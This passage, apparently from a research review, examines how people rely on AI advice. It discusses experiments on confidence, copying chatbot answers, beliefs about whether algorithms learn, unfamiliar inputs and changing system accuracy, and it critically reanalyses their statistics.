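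Between the two batches, about half the participants received a tutorial. They answered four more questions with AI advice, learned the right answers and read explanations for the ones they got wrong. Among the 87 tutorial participants who had misjudged their first score, the average error in their score estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14.

Some of this improvement would probably have happened without the tutorial. Someone who expects five right answers and gets two may be overconfident, but she has probably also been unlucky, and on average her luck will be better next time. Similarly, people who score unusually well on six questions tend to do worse on the next six, which could explain why the accuracy of people who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55% after the tutorial. The researchers suggest that the tutorial made these people overconfident or put them off the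 AI. Across everyone in the second batch, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed the data using participants without a tutorial as a comparison group, which largely removes the problem of luck. On questions where the AI was wrong, the tutorial changed final accuracy by −1.4 percentage points (95% CI −8.9 to 6.0), so a large benefit on those questions is unlikely.

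Liu takes this as evidence that people can become better at judging their own performance without becoming better at handling bad advice. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because neither analysis compared the improvement in self-assessment with the change among people who had no tutorial. The tutorial was also mainly meant to stop overconfident people from rejecting good advice, so any benefit was less likely to appear on questions where the AI was wrong.

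People who rarely change their answers are not necessarily good at spotting bad advice. Liu also reanalysed two experiments by Küper and colleagues. In one, 244 non-experts judged works of art. In the other, 223 people who averaged over 15 years' experience in dermatology judged skin conditions. The AI was wrong on five of the 24 cases in each experiment. The art participants switched to right advice about 31% of the time and to wrong advice 33% of the time. In dermatology, the figures were 10% and 15%. The dermatology participants switched much less often, whether from self-confidence or some other cause, but they were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

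Confidence may still offer some protection when an AI argues its case. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, wrote 30 difficult two-option questions about science, logic and probability. Ninety students who answered them without help were right 47% of the time but 64% confident on average. Other participants then discussed some of the questions with a language model for up to five minutes each, while it argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. The model was more persuasive when arguing for right answers than for wrong ones only if participants were already very confident, and it could persuade less confident participants of either.

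Participants who never learned the right answers did not notice how good their assistant was. An assistant that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that always argued for the right answer persuaded them 38% of the time. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive.

### How advice changes confidence

Chatbot users often have to decide whether to ask for advice at all. For *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch asked 200 Americans in early 2024 to plan four events, including a camping trip and a staff retreat. Before each one, participants rated their confidence in their own planning and in an AI's. They could then press a button to see a plan from a 2024 version of GPT-4. The researchers wrote the prompts, so participants' prompting skill made no difference.

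People who were less confident in themselves and more confident in the AI were more likely to ask for its plan, as Lee and Moray's account predicts. Those who asked then became more confident in the AI, while those who declined became more confident in themselves.

People had chosen their own groups, so the advice may not have caused the changes. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore randomly chose which of the 300 participants would receive the AI's plan. Receiving it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

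Participants gave these ratings right after submitting their plans, before they could learn how good the plans were, so their confidence in the AI must have risen because its output looked good. But the researchers had removed an important step from every AI plan. People who chose to see or use the AI's advice wrote more detailed plans, but often did not notice the missing step.

The rise in self-confidence is harder to interpret. Participants rated how confident they had been "in planning this event". Someone who has just received a decent plan may reasonably give a higher rating because this event is now better planned, without thinking that she has become a better planner. Researchers could test this by asking her to predict how well she would plan the next event without help, then having her do it. Colombatto and colleagues cite research that supports the interpretation that people overrate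 their own ability after getting help. It found that looking things up online led people to overrate their own knowledge.

If advice raises people's confidence in both the AI and themselves, Lee and Moray's account doesn't clearly predict whether they will ask again, because that depends on which confidence rises more.

### The disappearing "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested how AI advice affects whether people decline to answer when they are unsure. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

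In the first experiment, participants answered "I don't know" or an equivalent 36% of the time without an AI and 6% of the time when they could consult one. In a replication, the share fell from 44% to 3%.

The researchers chose questions that the AI would almost always get wrong. They used Step 3.5 Flash, a model that was easy to build into their survey, and asked about details too minor to appear in much online text. When they tested three stronger models in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives, but often got the others right. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to bad advice, and provide little evidence of how often a current chatbot would mislead them.

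The last three experiments also varied whether participants had money at stake. Those who did gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know": no AI | "I don't know": with AI | Right answers: no AI | Right answers: with AI |
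|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The AI displaced some of participants' right answers as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. Without money at stake in experiment 3, wrong answers rose from 40% of responses to 87% when the AI was available. Of this 47-point increase, 30 points came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer, and 17 from people who would otherwise have been right. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, as the researchers accepted, for example, green, brown or blue as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Someone who would only have guessed has good reason to prefer an answer from a source she thinks knows better.

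In experiment 2, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, the average was about 30 without the AI and 76 with it. The average without the AI includes people who had just said that they didn't know, but including them explains little of the gap. Even if all of them had rated their confidence at zero, the average for the remaining answers would have been only 36.

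Incentives made people more careful. In experiment 3, people asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.3 when it was not. With money at stake, they also gave more right answers when the AI was available, and said "I don't know" slightly more often. The AI's effect on "I don't know" responses was about as large with money at stake as without it. The researchers had expected the AI to weaken the effect of incentives on these responses, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments.

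Following the AI's advice still lost participants money. In experiment 3, participants who had money at stake and access to the AI were right on 16% of questions and wrong on 76%, losing an average of about 36 cents over six questions. Those without the AI lost about 3 cents, and someone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

### Copying a chatbot's answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, proposed the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand part of a task to a tool, such as one step to a calculator, but keep thinking about the problem. They add that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because it can be best to defer to a system that is usually better.

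In three experiments, 1,372 people solved seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Most could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong answer otherwise, always with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These two figures include puzzles on which they did not consult it.

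The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because it includes people who would have given the same wrong answer on their own. Participants did not record a first answer, so the number of such people is unknown. People working alone were wrong on 54% of the puzzles, and the chatbot gave the wrong answers that people tend to think of themselves. If the people who consulted it were similar to those working alone, it added only about 26 percentage points to their error rate on those puzzles.

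Wharton Executive Education (2026) summarises the finding as "the danger wasn't AI. It was deference to AI", but deference also produced the 25-point gain when the chatbot was right. Since the chatbot was right about half the time, relying on it did participants no harm on average. Those with access solved about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than those without it.

With the chatbot, participants' confidence rose more than their accuracy. People working alone were on average 65% confident, about 20 points above their accuracy. Those using the chatbot were 77% confident, about 26 points above their accuracy. Participants who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each puzzle, and their ratings were about the same whether the chatbot was set to give a right or wrong answer.

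People who trusted AI more were more likely to copy wrong answers. Across the three experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking or did better on a short intelligence test were less affected by whether the chatbot was right.

Across the three experiments, when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they copied its answer 73% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time. Shaw and Nave count copying the wrong answer as surrender and rejecting it and solving the puzzle as offloading. This does not fit their own definitions well, because surrender depends on how much thought someone gives to an answer, and they measured only the answers participants typed. Someone who checks the chatbot's reasoning but makes the same mistake therefore counts as having surrendered, while someone who copies a right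 answer without reading the puzzle does not.

### Is it a mistake to follow a usually reliable adviser?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain why people stopped saying "I don't know", because the AI in their study was nearly always wrong. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what people know when they delegate. Participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions to make the AI fail, and a participant who had not seen the film could not tell from the answer that it was wrong. If she had found chatbots right about most films, she should have expected this one to be right too, and confidence of around 76% may have been reasonable.

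Many of these participants may therefore have relied on the AI appropriately, by the definition used here, but been unlucky. The experiments show that making an answer available almost eliminates "I don't know" responses, even when the answer is wrong. They can't show whether people would be as ready to answer if they knew the AI was unreliable. The researchers acknowledge that they also didn't test an AI that is usually right. An experiment that varied the AI's accuracy and told participants how accurate it was could test both.

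The puzzle experiments are better evidence of a failure of judgment, because participants could check the answers themselves, for example by adding 10 cents to $1.10. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92% against 88%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Many participants in the control group could presumably have done the same if they had tried.

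They may still have had a good reason not to try. Suppose it takes two minutes to check an answer, and a check catches 80% of errors. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a user spends an average of 50 minutes checking for each error she catches. If it is right only half the time, as in these experiments, she spends five minutes. Participants who learned their results could discover that the chatbot was often wrong, which gave them more reason to check. But the same people also received the payments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing this from the effect of caring more about the answer.

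## Whether users think the system can learn and adapt

A pathologist may forgive a program's mistake if she thinks the program can adapt, but a program can adapt in several ways. It may learn from its errors, so that it would now correctly read a slide it misread last month. It may work in conditions that differ from its training, such as with images from a new scanner. Or it may adjust to her, such as by writing reports in the format she prefers. A program can do any of these without the others, so seeing one gives a user little reason to expect the rest.

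### Watching a system improve

Dietvorst's participants, who gave up on a statistical model after seeing it err, also believed that people learn from mistakes much better than algorithms do. If that belief was why they gave up on the model, people should be more forgiving of an algorithm that visibly improves. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 452 people in the US, who imagined managing a call centre and forecast the number of calls on particular days from facts such as the weekday and recent sales.

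Everyone made eight practice forecasts and learned the true number after each one. They then made a ninth forecast, with a bonus for accuracy, saw advice from either an "industry expert" or "prediction software", and could revise their answer. Two groups saw the advisor's estimates only for the ninth forecast, while the other four also saw them during practice. For half of the participants in those four groups, the advisor's error stayed at around 5.5%, and for the rest it fell from 12% in the first round to 7.8% in the second and 4.5% in the eighth. The expert and the software gave identical estimates. Participants had to notice the improvement themselves by comparing the estimates with the true numbers.

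| Average weight on the advice | Advisor not seen before | Seen, not improving | Seen improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 58% | 64% | 55% |
| Software | 75% | 40% | 64% |

Participants gave the improving software 24 points more weight than the steady software, although the improving software's average error over the eight rounds was slightly larger (6.3% against 5.5%). Comparisons between groups of this size had standard errors of about 12 points, so the true difference could be anything from almost nothing to nearly 50 points.

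Some difference in weight was justified. In a pretest, people's own forecasts were off by 5.5% on average. If their errors were independent of the software's, and the improving software's next error would be as small as its last, the best weight under the formula given earlier is about 50% for the steady software and 60% for the improving software. Participants therefore gave the improving software about the right weight and the steady software somewhat too little, but they gave the most weight to software whose record they had never seen.

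Improvement helped the software but not the expert, and the difference was statistically significant. This fits the idea that people already expect experts to learn but have to see software do it. If participants had simply judged the software by its last few forecasts, without thinking about learning, improvement should have helped the expert too.

### The belief that algorithms cannot learn

In *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) examined whether people think algorithms can learn, using seven studies whose plans they registered before collecting data. In the first, 200 people rated how well humans and algorithms could learn while doing a task. On a seven-point scale, humans scored 5.8 and algorithms 4.6 for recommending medical treatment, with a similar gap for judging personality.

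In the next study, participants read that either a psychologist or an algorithm had judged personality traits correctly 80% of the time. They trusted the psychologist slightly more (5.0 against 4.6) and thought the psychologist much more able to learn from mistakes (5.8 against 4.5). In a statistical analysis, the difference in perceived ability to learn accounted for part of the difference in trust. This is weak evidence that perceived ability to learn affects trust, because participants rated their trust first, and people who like an advisor may rate it highly on everything.

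The third study is stronger because it varied whether participants saw evidence that the advisor, an algorithm or a psychologist, had learned. Some of the 400 participants read only that the advisor was right 80% of the time. Others read that it was right 60% of the time in its first three months, 70% in its first six months and 80% in its first year. The extra figures raised trust in the algorithm from 4.5 to 5.0 but made no difference to trust in the psychologist.

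If read literally, these figures also imply that the improving advisor is now the better one. With a steady caseload, an advisor that was right 70% of the time in the first six months and 80% over the whole year must have been right 90% of the time in the second half. Participants could have trusted the algorithm more for that reason alone, although the same arithmetic applied to the psychologist.

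A later study of 800 people avoided the problem by giving separate figures for each year. Participants rated whether they would prefer an art curator or an algorithm to choose a picture for them, from 0 (curator) to 100 (algorithm). When they read that 65% of the algorithm's past selections had sold, their average rating was 41. When they read that the share had risen from 55% to 60% to 65%, it was 48. Evidence of learning therefore made the algorithm more attractive even though its current performance was no better, but people still leaned slightly towards the curator.

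Reich and colleagues also asked 300 people to choose between a psychologist and an algorithm, with the chance of a $1 bonus if they picked the more accurate one. Only 27% chose the algorithm when they knew nothing about its record. The share rose to 51% when they read that it was right 80% of the time, and to 66% when they read that it had improved to that level. More than half of the increase from 27% to 66% came from seeing any record at all. Participants never saw a record for the psychologist, so some may have preferred the advisor they knew more about.

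Even a system's name can affect whether people rely on it. In another study, participants could estimate the quality of an artwork themselves or leave the estimate to software. When the researchers called the software an "algorithm", 44% left the estimate to it, compared with 67% when they called it a "machine learning algorithm". Participants made only one choice, so they could not benefit from any later learning. The longer name may have suggested that the software had already learned a lot, or just that it was more modern.

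### When past improvement matters

Past improvement is a reason to rely on a system only if it helps predict the system's accuracy on the next case. Suppose a pathologist is right on 70% of difficult slides, and a program's accuracy has risen from 40% to 50% to 60% over three months. If they disagree on the next slide and she has no other information, she should keep her own answer. She would have more reason to rely on a program that has been right 80% of the time for years, even if it has never improved.

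An apparent trend can also be due to chance. Suppose a program never changes and is right on 60% of slides. If a user checks 20 slides a month, the program's score will rise in both the second and third months about one time in nine.

Even a real trend may not continue. If the developer released two better versions, the latest one will read the next slide, so its accuracy matters, not the first version's. A system that learns from each case may keep improving, but usually by less and less. The software in Berger's experiment cut its error by 4.2 percentage points after the first round and by only 0.1 after the seventh. Berger and colleagues add that real systems can also get temporarily worse as they learn, which they left out by using a smooth curve.

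### What a chatbot retains

"Machine learning" describes how developers build a system, and the learning often ends before anyone uses it. Some systems keep learning, such as search engines that reorder results according to what people click. Language models usually don't, because their weights, the numbers set during training that determine their output, normally stay fixed until the developer releases a new version.

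*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes the opposite mistakes of thinking that a chatbot learns from every conversation and thinking that it remembers nothing. Information can be in the model's weights, in the text of the current conversation, or in a store of notes and documents outside the model. The product adds selected items from that store to later prompts.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a museum closes at five, not six, and the chatbot apologises. The correction stays in the text the model works from for the rest of the conversation, so the chatbot will probably give the right time if she asks again. If she starts a new conversation the next day, it may say six again. If the product saved a note of her correction, it may say five, but other users will still get the wrong answer, and she may get the wrong hours for the museum next door.

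The apology could be the same in all these cases, so it is not evidence that anything has changed beyond the conversation. A developer may later train a new model on such conversations, but the user would still have to test it to find out whether it makes the same mistake.

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), several participants thought a chatbot's memory feature was a way to train the underlying model. One wondered whether it meant "comprehensively collecting new information" and then training the model further. These participants worried that private details might reach other people.

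The same belief could lead to misplaced reliance, because a user who thinks she has retrained the model may stop checking for an error she has already corrected. The study was about privacy, so it does not show whether this happens. Its findings are compatible with those of Reich and colleagues, whose participants had a low opinion of algorithms' ability to learn. Those participants judged advisors described in a sentence or two, while users of a chatbot that recalls last week's conversation have a reason to think it learns.

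### Adjusting to the individual user

Learning a user's preferences can make advice more accurate when those preferences determine the right answer, as they do for a music service. Whether the tissue on a slide is benign or malignant doesn't depend on what the pathologist prefers, so a program that learned she tends to call borderline slides benign, and became more likely to do the same, would suit her better without being right more often.

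She might still rely on it more. Lin cites research showing that people are more likely to trust and accept advice that fits their beliefs, and often discount advice far from their first judgment. So a system that moves towards the user's opinions can influence her decisions more while giving her less independent information.

Stored memories can also be wrong. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examines how faithfully ChatGPT's memories reflect what users said, and warns that unfaithful ones could lead to flawed personalisation. One stored entry describes a user who relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. An accurate entry like this could help a chatbot suggest a cheap clinic, but one inferred from a passing remark could distort its advice for months without the user knowing why.

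### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

Systems often do worse on inputs that differ from their training data (out-of-distribution inputs). Users could compensate by relying on the system less on these inputs, but only if they recognise them.

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested this with 1,296 people on each of three tasks. In two tasks, which used the ICPSR and COMPAS data sets, participants predicted from a defendant's record whether he would break the law or the terms of his release. In the third, they guessed someone's profession from a short biography. Each participant judged ten familiar cases and ten unfamiliar ones, in which the defendants' ages or the biographies' lengths differed from those in the AI's training data.

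| Accuracy | AI: familiar | AI: unfamiliar | People alone: familiar | People alone: unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants (ICPSR) | 68% | 55% | 61% | 56% |
| Defendants (COMPAS) | 66% | 56% | 60% | 55% |
| Professions | 84% | 77% | 64% | 68% |

On the two defendant tasks, participants' answers matched the AI's about 10 percentage points less often on unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that people seemed to recognise that the AI was more likely to be wrong. But agreement also fell in the control group, which never saw the AI's predictions, so at least part of the fall must have another cause, such as people and the AI using different clues on those cases. On the COMPAS task, the fall was not even statistically significant in two of the three groups that did see the predictions.

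On the profession task, agreement was higher on unfamiliar cases, but usually by less than two points. People with AI help did not significantly outperform the AI alone on any task, even where the AI was barely better than a coin toss.

According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), Chiang and Yin found in *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) that people relied on AI more when inputs differed from its training data, although it performed worse. This may be because unusual cases are also hard for people. For example, a pathologist who has never seen a certain kind of tissue may doubt her own reading and rely on the program, which may not have been trained on that tissue either.

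*Warnings and Endorsements* tested whether people correct an AI's numerical predictions by the right amount. Participants should have made larger corrections on unusual cases than on typical ones, but those who saw a mixture made corrections that were too similar in size. On average, their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who saw only one kind of case. This suggests that people can find a suitable correction for one kind of case but have trouble switching between the two.

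People can respond to unfamiliar cases when software detects them. In a second experiment, a warning that a case lay outside the range of the training data reduced the distance from the best prediction by 35%. Adding an endorsement of typical cases brought the reduction to 49%. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) similarly reports that people placed less trust in a health prediction when software gave it a low score because the input was unfamiliar.

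### The broken leg

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl described a case in which a person should clearly overrule a statistical prediction. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, because he nearly always goes on this day of the week. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The formula is reasonable, but it omits this decisive fact because broken legs are too rare to appear in its data.

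However, people may see exceptions to a statistical rule where there are none. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and statistical rules had the same information, and the clinicians never did better. In 1966, Sawyer extended the comparison to clinicians who had extra information, such as interviews, and still found no evidence that the clinicians did better.

Suppose a program answering yes-or-no questions is right in 80% of ordinary cases but only 10% of broken-leg cases, which make up 2 in every 100. A user who overrides the program only in those two cases will gain 1.6 right answers on average. If she also overrides it in eight ordinary cases that merely seem special, she will on average correct 3.4 errors in total but turn 6.6 right answers into wrong ones.

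Most judges also seem to lose accuracy by overriding algorithms. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. The researchers had to estimate part of this because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

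Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied staff who screen calls to a child-abuse hotline with a tool that scores each child's risk. Staff followed the tool less often when a technical fault made it display the wrong score. They knew what the caller had alleged, which may have helped them notice that a score looked wrong. This shows that people can override a tool selectively, but it doesn't show how many of the overrides were right.

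Someone who has a decisive fact may still use it badly. Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a shop will sell 1,000 umbrellas, and the manager knows that a rival nearby is closing, which should add 200 sales. She should forecast 1,200. If she makes her own forecast of 1,100 and averages it with the algorithm's, she gets 1,050 and loses most of the benefit of knowing about the closure. In an ordinary week, she may know nothing extra, but averaging will still pull the algorithm's forecast towards her less accurate one.

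*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* found this pattern when participants forecast demand for 20 products. They gave the algorithm much the same weight whether or not they knew something it didn't, which increased their errors by 20% to 61%. Showing them which facts the algorithm used reduced errors by 25%, presumably because they could then see what it was missing. Encouraging them to change its forecast only to account for their private information reduced errors by 34%. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* gives a theoretical reason to ask people only how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for what they know, rather than asking for a complete forecast of their own. People's judgments contain random error, so asking only for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions.

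A chatbot user can also tell the model about the broken leg and ask again. The new answer will take that fact into account, but may give it too much weight. It may also repeat her own conclusion if she included it, as the chatbot in Everett's trial often did with doctors' diagnoses. She can reduce this risk by giving the model the fact without her conclusion.

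## How reliance responds when the system's accuracy changes

A user who has learned when to follow a system can still misjudge its advice after its accuracy changes if she doesn't notice that its past record no longer applies.

### Old evidence and new

A simple count shows why people take time to adjust when a system's accuracy changes. A pathologist with no firm opinion of a program can start with one imagined success and one imagined failure, and estimate its accuracy as successes divided by cases. The program gets 16 of its first 20 slides right, so her estimate rises from 1/2 to 17/22, or 77%. Then a fault cuts its accuracy to 20%, and it gets only 2 of the next 10 right. Her estimate is now 19/32, or 59%, so she still thinks the program is usually right. Her estimate would fall to 50% only after another ten slides at the new rate.

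With a longer record, her estimate changes more slowly. If the program had first got 160 of 200 slides right, the same ten bad slides would lower her estimate only from 80% to 77%, and she would need about 200 slides at the new rate before it fell to 50%. The count follows Bayes' rule for a program whose accuracy never changes, so it gives a slide from last year as much weight as one from this morning.

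She can respond faster by discounting old evidence. After each slide, she moves her estimate by a fixed fraction, α, of the distance between it and the outcome, which is 1 if the program was right and 0 if it was wrong:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

Psychologists call this the delta rule, and α the learning rate. With a high learning rate, her estimate follows a change quickly but also fluctuates when nothing has changed.

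| Learning rate | Average estimate after the 10 bad slides, starting from 77% | Fall after a single mistake, starting from 80% | Typical error while accuracy stays at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 62% | 2 points | 5 points |
| 0.10 | 40% | 8 points | 9 points |
| 0.35 | 21% | 28 points | 18 points |

The best rate depends on how often the program changes and by how much, which she usually doesn't know.

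In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) tested which rule people use to learn how reliable an automated system is. They reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with an automated adviser. After each ship, the students learned the right answer and estimated the chance that the adviser would be right next time. In most conditions, the adviser's accuracy changed without warning, in one case from 90% to 30% and back.

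The equal-weight count fit the students' estimates poorly. In two of the eight conditions, it fit worse than a model in which people never learned. One of the two was the condition in which the adviser's accuracy stayed constant, as the count assumes.

The model that did best overall keeps two running estimates, a slow one (learning rate about 0.01 to 0.04) and a fast one (about 0.1 to 0.4). In this model, people report the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than a threshold, typically around 30 points, in which case they report the fast one.

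Suppose both estimates start at 80%, with rates of 0.03 and 0.35. One mistake lowers them to 78% and 52%. The gap is within the threshold, so the user reports 78%. A second mistake lowers them to 75% and 34%. The gap now exceeds the threshold, so she reports 34%. If the next answer is right, the estimates rise to 76% and 57%, the gap is within the threshold again, and she reports 76%.

This could help explain why some experiments find people slow to change their minds and others find them quick to give up on an algorithm. In the earlier example, ten mixed results would move the slow estimate about half as far as Bayes' rule requires, close to what Biswas and colleagues observed. A short run of errors would activate the fast one. But no single model fitted everyone best, and the students were estimating accuracy rather than deciding whether to follow advice.

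### A chess adviser that gets worse

In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (2022), Chong, Zhang and colleagues had 100 participants solve 30 chess puzzles with advice from an AI. *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022), which describes the study's data, reports that participants chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move and learned whether that move was good. They then rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. After the 20th puzzle, the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% for one group and rose from 20% to 80% for the other.

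Liu reanalysed the data in 2026. In the group whose AI got worse, participants made a good final move on 70% of puzzles 11 to 20, but on 21% of the next five, almost exactly the rate expected if they had copied the AI every time. Their first moves, made before they saw the AI's suggestion, did not worsen comparably, so harder puzzles can't explain the fall. On the last five puzzles, their rate of good final moves rose to 33%.

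Chong and colleagues conclude that people's confidence in themselves, not in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions. They also found that people often blamed themselves for the AI's failures. This can create a cycle in which a chess player makes a bad move on the AI's advice, doubts her own ability, and becomes more likely to accept the next suggestion.

The feedback made this mistake easy because it showed people who gave up a good move for the AI's bad one that they had failed, but not that they would have succeeded alone. In event-planning experiments by Colombatto and colleagues, by contrast, plausible AI plans raised people's confidence in themselves. People may therefore both credit and blame themselves for the system's performance.

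Chong and colleagues assigned the AI's accuracy at random but not people's confidence, so the link between self-confidence and reliance could have another cause. Weak players probably feel less confident and also have better reason to take advice. Not everyone can have stayed in the trap, since performance improved towards the end. Part of that improvement may have been luck, however, because the AI made only about two good suggestions in the last ten puzzles, and they may not have been evenly spread.

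### Measuring loss and recovery

A drop from 70% to 21% is worse than a drop from 30% to 21%, so Liu divides performance at each point by performance before the change. In the first five puzzles after the AI got worse, participants kept 0.21/0.70, or 30%, of their earlier performance. In the last five they kept 47%. The deepest loss was therefore 70%, and the average loss was 62%:

average loss = average of (1 − performance now / performance before), counting any gain as zero

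The average distinguishes a brief drop from a lasting one of the same size. Liu also counts participants as recovered when they return to 90% of their own earlier performance. Of the 48 participants who had done well enough beforehand to give a usable baseline, only four (8.3%) reached that level in the last five puzzles.

Most of the others may have been unable to recover by Liu's measure, however well they adapted. Suppose a player finds a good move on 40% of puzzles alone and on 70% with a good AI. When the AI fails, the best she can normally do is ignore it and go back to 40%. She has adapted perfectly, but by Liu's measure she has lost 43% of her performance and not recovered. If she copies the failing AI, she drops to 20%. Of the 50 points she then loses, 30 come from losing good advice and 20 from following bad advice. Comparing people's final moves with their own first moves would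 isolate the loss from following bad advice.

For systems that err occasionally, Liu measures how much people's accuracy changes after they receive advice, counting only the cases where the advice was wrong. In the experiment where non-experts judged works of art, wrong advice lowered accuracy from 51% to 34%. Among people with experience in dermatology, accuracy fell from 51% to 44%.

In a third experiment, 258 people planned trips in six versions of a task that varied in complexity and uncertainty. When the advice was wrong, final accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across versions. Most of that difference existed before people saw any advice, so the range is a poor measure of how well they resisted bad advice. On average, the wrong advice lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

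In the art experiment, participants who lost the least accuracy to wrong advice also tended to be less accurate when the advice was right, so a small loss does not necessarily show good judgment.

### Gradual change without feedback

In many jobs, a system's accuracy changes over time and its users aren't told the right answers. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, asked 98 people to judge 300 times whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares. The squares were split 51 to 49, and each image appeared for 1.2 seconds after an automated recommendation. The recommendations' accuracy rose from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points for one group and fell by the same steps for the other.

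Trust fell in both groups. When another 49 people started with an aid that was 70% accurate, their trust rose as the aid improved. The researchers suggest that a very poor start can do lasting damage to trust, and that developers should aim for about 70% accuracy before releasing a system that will improve.

The evidence for that figure is weak. The researchers recruited the 70% group separately. In the first 50 trials, that group trusted its aid less than the 50% group had, although its aid was better. The two groups may have differed from the start, and the 70% group had more room to gain trust because it began with less.

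Participants also had little to go on. Without the right answers, they could observe only how often the aid agreed with their own impressions. If a person is right with probability a, the aid is right with probability r, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

As the aid improves from guessing to perfect, its agreement with someone who is right 75% of the time rises from 50% to 75%. Its agreement with someone who is right 60% of the time rises only to 60%. If the more confident participants were also better at the task, this may explain why their trust followed the aid's accuracy more closely.

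The same laboratory ran a version in which participants gave their own answer before seeing the aid's. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found that trust barely changed among 80 participants, whether the aid improved or got worse. Reliance, measured as the share of disagreements in which participants switched to the aid's answer, tended to rise when the aid improved and fall when it got worse. The two trends clearly differed, although neither was statistically significant by itself.

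Participants' final accuracy followed the aid's accuracy much more strongly. This would have happened even if people had not adjusted to the aid, although both papers treat it as a sign that they did. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time alone and switches to the aid's answer in half of all disagreements, however accurate the aid is. If her errors and the aid's are independent, her final accuracy will be 60% when the aid performs at chance and 85% when it is always right.

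In a deepfake-detection experiment, *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) used a computational model to show that participants' willingness to agree with the AI depended on their trust, which changed with what they expected of the AI.

### When good advice returns

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) examined a temporary decline in the accuracy of advice. Its 131 participants classified 216 images, either geometric shapes or pictures that might be real or AI-generated. They did this once alone and once with advice they believed came from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first third of the images. Its accuracy then dropped to 75%, 60% and 45% before returning to 90% for the last third.

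The researchers measured performance by d′, which shows how well someone tells two categories apart and is zero for guessing. It fell from about 2.0 to between 1.3 and 1.4 while the advice was worse, then returned to 2.0. Because the advice was equally good before and after this period, comparing performance at those two times is a fairer test of lasting change than measuring accuracy during a drift. The temporary drop in quality seems to have had no lasting effect on how well people used the advice.

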